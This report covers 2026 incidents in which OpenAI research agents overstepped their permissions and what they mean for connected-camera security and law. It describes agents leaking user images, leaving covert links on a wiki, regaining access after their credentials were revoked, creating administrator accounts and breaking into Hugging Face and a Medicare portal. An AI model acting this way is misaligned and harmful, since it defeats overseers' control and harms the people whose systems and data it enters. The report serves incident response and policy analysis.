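In September 2026, OpenAI said it had found 53 instances in which its agents posted ChatGPT users' uploaded images to image-hosting sites. The agents had access to the images in the research environment because OpenAI trains and tests its models on some consumer data, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. The links weren't publicly listed, and the hosting companies have removed most of the images. OpenAI won't say whether the images showed real people or when the agents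 posted them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. It does say the agents posted them before it added its new safeguards.

The agents had those images for legitimate work, not through a break-in, and could reach somewhere to upload them. A camera assistant could do the same if it had the footage and an open connection.

An agent can also send data out through a destination it is approved to use. In *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, Abdullahi warns companies not to treat nominally read-only access as a complete boundary, and advises them to test whether an agent can use an approved tool to write or send messages. Volume alerts may not catch this activity. Fortune reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help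 one another. Few alert thresholds would catch that rate of about one edit every three days. A camera's owner should check whether a stranger could read what the agent puts on each approved service.

### Revoking access and keeping the evidence

When an alert has no explanation, the first step is to suspend the agent's token without deleting its account, because deleting the account may also remove its history. The next step is to find everything else that could let the agent back in.

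OpenAI had to intervene repeatedly to stop AI agents that exceeded their permissions. Staff revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet by another route on 8 July. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and regained administrator access. The next day, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported that the whole family of research models was shut down by 23 July, but then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

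For a camera system, the list would include:

- the access token and any refresh token
- accounts, invitations and sharing links that the agent created
- automations it set up, which may keep running without it
- passwords and keys stored anywhere it could read

As with any revocation, the job isn't finished if the old token still works.

Some credentials needed replacing long before the incident. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. Gulf News reports that agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts at four other services. If a camera password or key has ever been public, the owner has to change it, because copies may remain even after the page is removed.

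Camera evidence disappears quickly. A system that keeps footage for three days will then delete the clips an agent viewed, and restarting a camera to remove malware such as Mirai also clears the memory that held it. Before restarting or resetting anything, the owner should copy the access log, the relevant clips, the camera's settings and account list, and the agent's conversation, permissions and model version. The copies should be stored somewhere the agent has never had access to.

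On 20 July, OpenAI's responders identified Hugging Face as the victim when they found its credentials among files saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had come across the same storage account. Without the files, the two companies might have kept investigating the same break-in separately.

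Explaining why an agent acted takes more than a list of its actions. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members from METR, a research nonprofit, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the same models in similar situations for a fuller inquiry. An ordinary camera owner can't provide all that, but the vendor can at least keep the model version involved. The usual sign of lost evidence is a report that gives the date of an access but not what the agent saw.

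### Notifying those affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and announced it publicly the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It notified most other organisations later, reaching dozens by 25 September and more than 100 by 26 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for further cases.

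OpenAI's hundred notices cover several kinds of incident, not only break-ins. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the criteria for a notice: a model may have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available, or otherwise harmed a site, for example by leaving text that someone had to clean up. Constantin adds that some agents read US Census data with publicly available developer keys, and that OpenAI found no evidence of improper access to Census accounts.

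OpenAI also chose when to notify. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* cites a Reuters report that the company had known for weeks about agents writing on a wiki and kept quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face case. OpenAI replied that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour and that it was working on one.

OpenAI will probably never notify the owners of the 53 images its agents leaked. The company strips account details before training, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes its explanation that its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from "reassociating" the images with the people who supplied them. The images came from users who hadn't opted out of training, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*.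 Removing names protects people if someone reads the data, but it also means nobody can warn them after a leak. A camera vendor that trains on customers' clips would have the same problem, and a clip of somebody's hallway may identify the household even without a name. It would be safer for the vendor to train only on clips from customers who agree, and to keep agents that handle the clips off the internet.

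### The Medicare portal: 84 days from access to notice

Of the notices with known dates, the slowest concerned an OpenAI agent that gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August | Discovery | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | The Australian government receives notice | 84 |
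| Week of 21 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks about the incident publicly | 95 or more |

Discovery took at least 44 days and the notice came at most 40 days later, so detection was the longer delay whichever August date is right. The delay in giving notice is harder to excuse. A few days to confirm the facts would be reasonable, but the government waited at least ten days after the discovery for the notice, and it couldn't check its own logs or close the gap in the meantime.

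Transluce, an outside research organisation, said it had uncovered details about the agents that breached an Australian government website, according to Mills. Notification has failed when an affected organisation learns about unauthorised access from researchers or journalists instead of the company responsible.

The timeline also gives a minimum period for keeping logs. A portal that deleted its access logs after 30 or 60 days would have had no entries left from 18 June when the notice arrived. Keeping them for 90 days would have left six days to copy them. Access logs are tiny compared with video. At an assumed 200 bytes an entry, five openings a day add up to 365 kilobytes in a year, so camera system operators have little reason to keep logs for less than a year.

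In a useful notice about a camera, the vendor would tell the recipient which camera the agent accessed and when, whether it watched live video or recordings, whether any copy left the system, which credentials no longer work and what to do now. Neighbours and visitors in the footage don't have accounts, so the vendor can't reach them, but the owner often can.

### Estimating how often agents do this

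The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran agents 122 times with access to the live internet. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 14% through chance alone.

The one-in-twelve rate cannot be assumed to hold for home assistants, because the institute's agents ran without the safeguards that a company puts around a product. These include instructions to stay within bounds, filters that stop dangerous requests and a second model that reviews risky steps. Tests without safeguards are useful because they show what the model itself tends to do. Estimating the rate for a product would require testing it with its own safeguards on a sample of the tasks its customers set.

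OpenAI reports that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the ordinary ChatGPT set-up and instructions. The company describes similar results with its coding product as preliminary, and no outsider has confirmed them. If the institute's figure also fell a hundredfold, which nobody has shown, the rate would be about one run in 1,200. A product that handled a million comparable tasks a day would still produce over 800 such runs, so alerts would remain necessary even if the safeguards worked as well as OpenAI hopes.

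### What the incidents imply for cameras

None of these incidents is known to have involved a camera, microphone, plate reader or other sensor. The closest case is the 53 images, which people had uploaded themselves.

That is mildly reassuring, because OpenAI is searching its own agents' records and could find an intrusion into a camera even if the camera kept no log. But the review is unfinished, and OpenAI generally withholds the names of those affected, so a camera operator could be among the hundred without the public knowing.

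The agents in these cases went wherever they expected to find an answer, which suggests when cameras would be at risk. For a hacking test or a question about health statistics, they had no reason to try a camera, but an agent looking for a stolen van or a missing person would. Many cameras would also be easier to get into than Hugging Face was. A household assistant with a doable task, a few tools and its safeguards switched on has much less reason and opportunity to go looking for answers elsewhere than those agents did.

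Detection would almost certainly be worse in a family's home. Hugging Face has staff who watch its systems, and they caught the attack within days. A family has no such staff, so the vendor has to run the alerts for them. The vendor can test its response by giving a staff member an assistant's token for a test household, having them request access to a second camera at three in the morning, and timing how long the token keeps working.

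## Meeting the legal duties, and where the law is unclear

If an assistant's token can open a camera the owner never agreed to share, the vendor has a security fault and may also have broken the law. The camera's maker, the organisation that runs the camera, the AI system's developer and the AI system's user each have different duties. Legislation sets out most of the duties of makers and operators, but the law is much less clear about an AI agent that enters a system nobody told it to enter.

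| Who bears the duty | Main source of the duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker selling in the EU | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
| Device maker selling in the UK | Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act | In force since 29 April 2024 |
| Device maker in the US | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | In force, enforced case by case |
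| Camera operator in the EU | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | In force since May 2018 |
| Police in the EU | AI Act's ban on live biometric identification, with exceptions | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| AI developer or user in the US | Hacking statute, negligence law and state consumer law | In force, but courts have barely begun to apply them to agents |

### What the EU requires of device makers

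The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation of 2024, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, a maker may not put a camera with a known exploitable flaw on the EU market. The camera must come with secure settings, check who is asking for access, process only the data it needs and be able to record access to that data. The maker must supply free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is likely to be in use for less time.

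The Act also covers the maker's servers if the device needs them for one of its functions. It would probably cover servers that a robot vacuum sends its floor plans through, so a missing permission check like DJI's would count as a fault in the product itself.

Security cameras, baby monitors and smart door locks are on a list of "important" products. Their makers can assess their own compliance only if they follow standards or certification schemes that the EU recognises. Otherwise an outside body must assess it. Robot vacuums aren't on the list, so a maker like DJI can assess its own compliance.

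The reporting duties already apply, including to cameras sold years ago. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are the same for severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the notification. The maker must also inform affected users.

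These duties would not have covered every case described earlier. Suppose the CameraSwarm break-ins had happened in October 2026, to cameras on the EU market. Dahua would have had 24 hours to report its login flaws once it had reliable evidence of the 1,923 break-ins that exploited them. The 12,324 break-ins that attacked passwords might not have triggered this duty, because guessing a weak password that the owner chose doesn't exploit a flaw in the camera.

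It is also unclear whether the duty to report actively exploited flaws would have covered the DJI case. A flaw counts as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it, and the Act's preamble excludes flaws that people find through good-faith research. A stranger could therefore have had access to data from 7,000 vacuums without triggering that duty. DJI might still have had to report the exposure as a severe incident, or as an actively exploited flaw if one of its "potential exceptions" turned out to be malicious.

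Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Until the remaining duties begin, the EU's radio equipment rules provide some of the missing protection. Since August 2025 they have required internet-connected wireless devices to protect networks and personal data, but they don't guarantee buyers five years of updates.

### The UK rules on passwords and updates

The UK rules are much shorter. Under regulations made in 2023, each consumer device must have a password that is unique to it or set by the owner. A unique password can't be based on a simple counter, public information or a serial number that the maker hasn't properly scrambled. Mirai's list of 60-odd factory logins would be useless against devices that comply. The rule wouldn't have kept strangers out of Dahua's remote-viewing service, though, because attackers used the serial numbers to find cameras,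 not to sign in to them.

The maker must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and the date until which the device will get security updates. The regulations set no minimum period, so a maker can lawfully promise only six months. A buyer should check the end date before paying. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

None of the three requirements involves testing whether one customer's credential gives access to another customer's device, so a vacuum could meet all three and still have the same flaw as DJI's.

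### What the Federal Trade Commission ordered

The United States has no general federal law on the security of connected devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, instead relies on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which it has used against three camera companies. All three settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

| | TRENDnet, 2013 | Ring, 2023 | Verkada, 2024 |
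|---|---|---|---|
| What failed, according to the FTC | A software flaw let strangers watch cameras without a login, and the company sent passwords unencrypted | Employees and contractors could watch customers' private videos, and weak login protection let hackers take over accounts | The company did not require strong passwords, properly limit access or encrypt customer data |
| Scale | Live feeds from nearly 700 cameras posted online | About 55,000 US customers' accounts | More than 150,000 cameras |
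| What the company had to do | Run a security programme with outside assessments for 20 years, and give customers two years of free support | Run a privacy and security programme, add stronger login checks, and delete certain videos and anything derived from them | Run a security programme with outside assessments for 20 years |
| What it paid | Nothing | $5.8 million, for customer refunds | $2.95 million, over marketing emails |

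Verkada exposed the most cameras, but its penalty was for breaking the rules on commercial email. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, which is why TRENDnet paid nothing, but it can fine one for breaking the email law. Even a settlement without a fine has force, because a company that breaks an FTC order can be fined over $50,000 for each violation.

Ring's payment was about $105 for each hijacked account. The deletion order may have mattered more to the company, since it covered algorithms and AI models developed from videos that Ring should not have reviewed. A vendor that trains an AI system on customers' footage without proper permission could therefore lose the system as well as the footage.

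### What data protection law asks of operators

A company that runs cameras in the EU is usually a "controller" under the GDPR, meaning it decides why and how to use the recordings. Households are mostly exempt, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014, in a case from the Czech Republic, that the exemption doesn't cover a home camera that films the public street.

The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, not particular products, so measures that were enough when guards watched ten screens may not be enough once an AI tool can search all 300 cameras.

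Purpose limitation, the second duty, forbids using data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which the controller collected it. A shop that filmed its stockroom to catch thieves can search the footage for a missing crate. A manager who asks the AI tool which employees take long breaks is using the same cameras and login for a different purpose. The shop would have to show that the new use is compatible or find a separate legal basis for it.

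The GDPR's definition of a data breach includes accidental as well as unlawful access to personal data, so an operator can have a breach that nobody intended. It does not matter whether a burglar, a guard or an AI agent opened the camera outside the medical room without authorisation. The operator must tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the people in the footage is high, the operator must normally tell them too.

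But this duty falls on the organisation whose data was exposed. Had the Australian Medicare portal been in the EU, the government's 72-hour deadline would have started only when OpenAI notified it, 84 days after the access. The GDPR doesn't clearly require the company behind an intruding agent to warn the victim.

### Live face recognition by police

The EU's AI Act (2024) bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, for example by comparing every face on a city's cameras with a watch list as people walk past. It allows three exceptions, and only where the use is strictly necessary:

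- a search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- a specific and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes the Act lists, such as murder or armed robbery, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

National law must also permit the use. The police have to assess the effect on people's rights and get approval from a court or an independent authority before they start. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if the request is refused.

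The ban leaves out several kinds of tracking. It doesn't cover a search of last week's recordings, which comes under separate rules that take effect later. A number plate isn't biometric data, so the ban wouldn't apply to a live search for someone's car. The ban also doesn't cover a supermarket that runs face recognition for its own purposes, although the GDPR heavily restricts this.

The Act also bans anyone from using an AI system to build a face-recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or from camera footage. A company whose agent built such a database from thousands of badly protected doorbell cameras would have trouble arguing that the cameras had been open to anyone.

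### Whether an agent can commit computer misuse

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. For its basic offence, prosecutors must prove that a person:

1. accessed a computer
2. had no authorisation, or went beyond it
3. obtained information as a result
4. did this intentionally

Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

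In the Hugging Face case, the second and third points are easy to prove, since OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and downloaded private code. It is harder to find a person who meant it to happen, because no employee asked the agents to break in. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". Leonard Bailey, who used to head a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

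Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks this defence gets weaker with each incident. The first company whose agents broke out could say it had no idea they might, but in his view nobody can say that after a second, third or fourth incident. The argument has force, but knowing that agents sometimes break in is different from knowing that a particular agent is about to enter a particular computer. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, sets a standard closer to the second kind of knowledge. He says in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning substantially certain that the crime would occur.

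Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) mentions the case of Robert Morris, which looks like a precedent but differs from OpenAI's on intent. In 1988 Morris released a program that spread out of control and disabled much of the early internet, and a court convicted him although he hadn't meant to cause the damage. The appeal court held that the intent requirement applied only to the access, and Morris had meant his program to enter other people's computers. OpenAI denies intending the access.

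The same distinction limits a theory in Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), which suggests that a company could be liable under a part of the CFAA with a recklessness standard if it disabled an AI model's safeguards while leaving the model connected to outside networks. That part applies recklessness only to the damage caused, and still requires that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. The CFAA also lets victims sue, but not over negligent software design, which is close to what a victim of a badly contained agent would want to allege.

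### When the permission is wider than the instruction

The CFAA has a second gap that matters for cameras. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he did not break the CFAA, despite his improper purpose, because he had not entered any part of the system that was closed to him. The Sedgwick police chief would have the same defence under the CFAA, though other laws might still apply to him.

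This rule could also benefit an AI agent. If a token opens all six cameras in a house and the owner has only told the agent in the chat to keep out of the nursery, a court might find that the nursery camera was never closed to it. If the token covers only the front door camera and the agent gets into the nursery camera anyway, that defence fails, so narrow permissions help to prove unauthorised access as well as prevent it.

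### Who "accesses" a website when an agent does the clicking

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on whether the person using an AI agent or the company behind it is the one accessing a computer. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that shops for users. Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed on Amazon's site, and a lower court had ordered them off.

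The Ninth Circuit reversed that order. It called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), and held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers. The reason was technical. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains how the assistant worked:

1. The user asked for a product, and the user's own browser opened Amazon.
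2. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers sent back directions on where to go next.
4. The user's browser carried them out, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* notes that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and expected the legal understanding of agents to change. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September.

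By the same reasoning, a camera assistant that works through the app on the owner's phone resembles Comet, so the owner would be the one accessing the camera. Many assistants instead run on the developer's servers, which contact the camera vendor's cloud directly, and the ruling doesn't decide who accesses the camera in that case. It helps even less with the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents ran inside OpenAI and had no outside user.

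An owner who is the legal user isn't automatically guilty of whatever the agent does. If she asks it to find out who took a parcel and it tries the factory password on a neighbour's camera, she did not intend that access. If she then sees in the log that it got in and asks it to look again tomorrow, she probably intends the second access. An owner should disconnect the agent and tell the neighbour as soon as the log shows such access.

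### Negligence and product liability

A victim who wants compensation can sue for negligence, which does not require proof of intent. The victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm.

The second step would be hardest for Hugging Face. A victim would need to establish what reasonable care means when testing a frontier model, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Weil argues in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that relaxing a model's safeguards to measure what it can do was not obviously unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time. However, the alert OpenAI had on 27 June and the serious compromise of its own network on 5 July would help a claimant. Calo told The Straits Times that foreseeability should be much easier to prove from now on. Hugging Face has said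 it will not sue for the time being.

An employer is liable for what employees do wrong in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Weil explains that this rule doesn't extend to AI agents because they have no legal duties of their own to breach. If the law changed, he thinks OpenAI would probably be liable for the Hugging Face attack. He compares it to a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents resemble the first bouncer because they were pursuing the test score OpenAI had set them.

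A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, a court can presume it.

| | Negligence | Product liability under the new EU directive |
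|---|---|---|
| What the victim proves | A failure to take reasonable care, which caused the harm | A defect, which caused the harm |
| Best defence | We did what a careful company would have done | The product was as safe as people are entitled to expect |
| Agent breaks out of an internal test | Possible, if the company ignored warnings | Doubtful, because the developer hasn't put the model on the market |
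| Household assistant unlocks the door to a burglar | Possible, against the developer or perhaps the owner | Possible, for injuries and for property that isn't used only for work |
| Assistant shows a stranger the bedroom camera | Depends on whether national law compensates for it | Unlikely, unless the victim suffers a recognised psychological injury |

The last row shows a serious gap for camera owners. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not an invasion of privacy by itself. A victim in the EU would do better to claim under the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress.

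Some lawyers want strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its agent does even if the company was careful. Weil compares AI developers to keepers of wild animals, who are liable for the harm an escaped tiger does even if its cage was sound. Under this rule, victims would not have to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. A careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same accident, but should have fewer accidents.

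### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other agent incidents. He brought claims for unfair competition, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, which covers harm to a community or a considerable number of people, but none under the hacking statute. Neither claim requires him to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to break in.

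The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts and redacted messages. It also argues that people who rely on connected devices should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

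OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. In a longer reply, reported in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by agents.

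The two sides disagree most directly about openness, and the documents exchanged in the case may help settle that dispute. Other laboratories had similar incidents, but that isn't much of a defence to a charge of misleading customers. It could help OpenAI more on whether its precautions were normal for the industry.

The complaint's most quoted number comes from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks.

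California wants the profits from the alleged misconduct, a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and a court order changing OpenAI's practices. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for the company. The court might count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled, but the order and the profits are still likely to matter more. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

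Four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have brought a wider case under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and argues that none of them can reliably control its systems. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the alleged conduct.

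### Whether agents need new rules

The first argument for binding rules is that companies can legally keep some incidents secret. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to report only "critical safety incidents", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. These incidents cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or involve deception that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that watched 10,000 families through their own cameras might meet none of these tests. The article concludes that OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose the incidents it disclosed.

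Supporters can also argue that lawsuits come too late. Court-ordered damages for a break-in don't undo the loss of privacy when a stranger has seen inside someone's bedroom. There may also not be enough money to cover the largest accidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint quotes a warning, from a document for Anthropic's share offering, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. NPR also notes that the agreement on responsible development that the major companies signed at the White House is nonbinding.

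Sokhansanj (2026) suggests in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that Congress may need to act because hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. According to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". If the bill covers only operators who intend the break-in, it would change little for a case like Hugging Face's, but if it covers operators regardless of intent, a hobbyist would be guilty of a crime when his assistant tries a neighbour's default password.

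That danger is the best argument for relying on existing laws. Techdirt says people have long stretched the CFAA to attack anything they disliked on a computer, and a broader version would give them more room to do so. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Existing law also offers more options than it appears to. California sued without a new statute, and after the Perplexity ruling Amazon can still try claims based on contract and other civil wrongs. Technical rules could also go out of date quickly, because NIST concedes that current technology can't yet meet all its principles for agent identity.

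These objections are persuasive against a wider crime and against writing today's technical methods into law, but they are much weaker against a duty to notify, which needs no new technology and criminalises nobody. The Cyber Resilience Act already sets notification deadlines for device makers, and it states what a product must achieve while leaving the methods to standards. A similar rule could require AI developers who discover that their agent has entered a system to warn its owner within 72 hours. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access in August, so the Australian government would have heard by 3 September at the latest, a week before it did.

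An organisation buying an AI agent for its cameras can get much of this by contract. It can require the developer to report any access outside the agreed permissions within 72 hours, keep the logs for a year and hand them over on request. The neighbours and passers-by in the footage are not parties to that contract and probably could not enforce it, which is one reason to put the duty in law.
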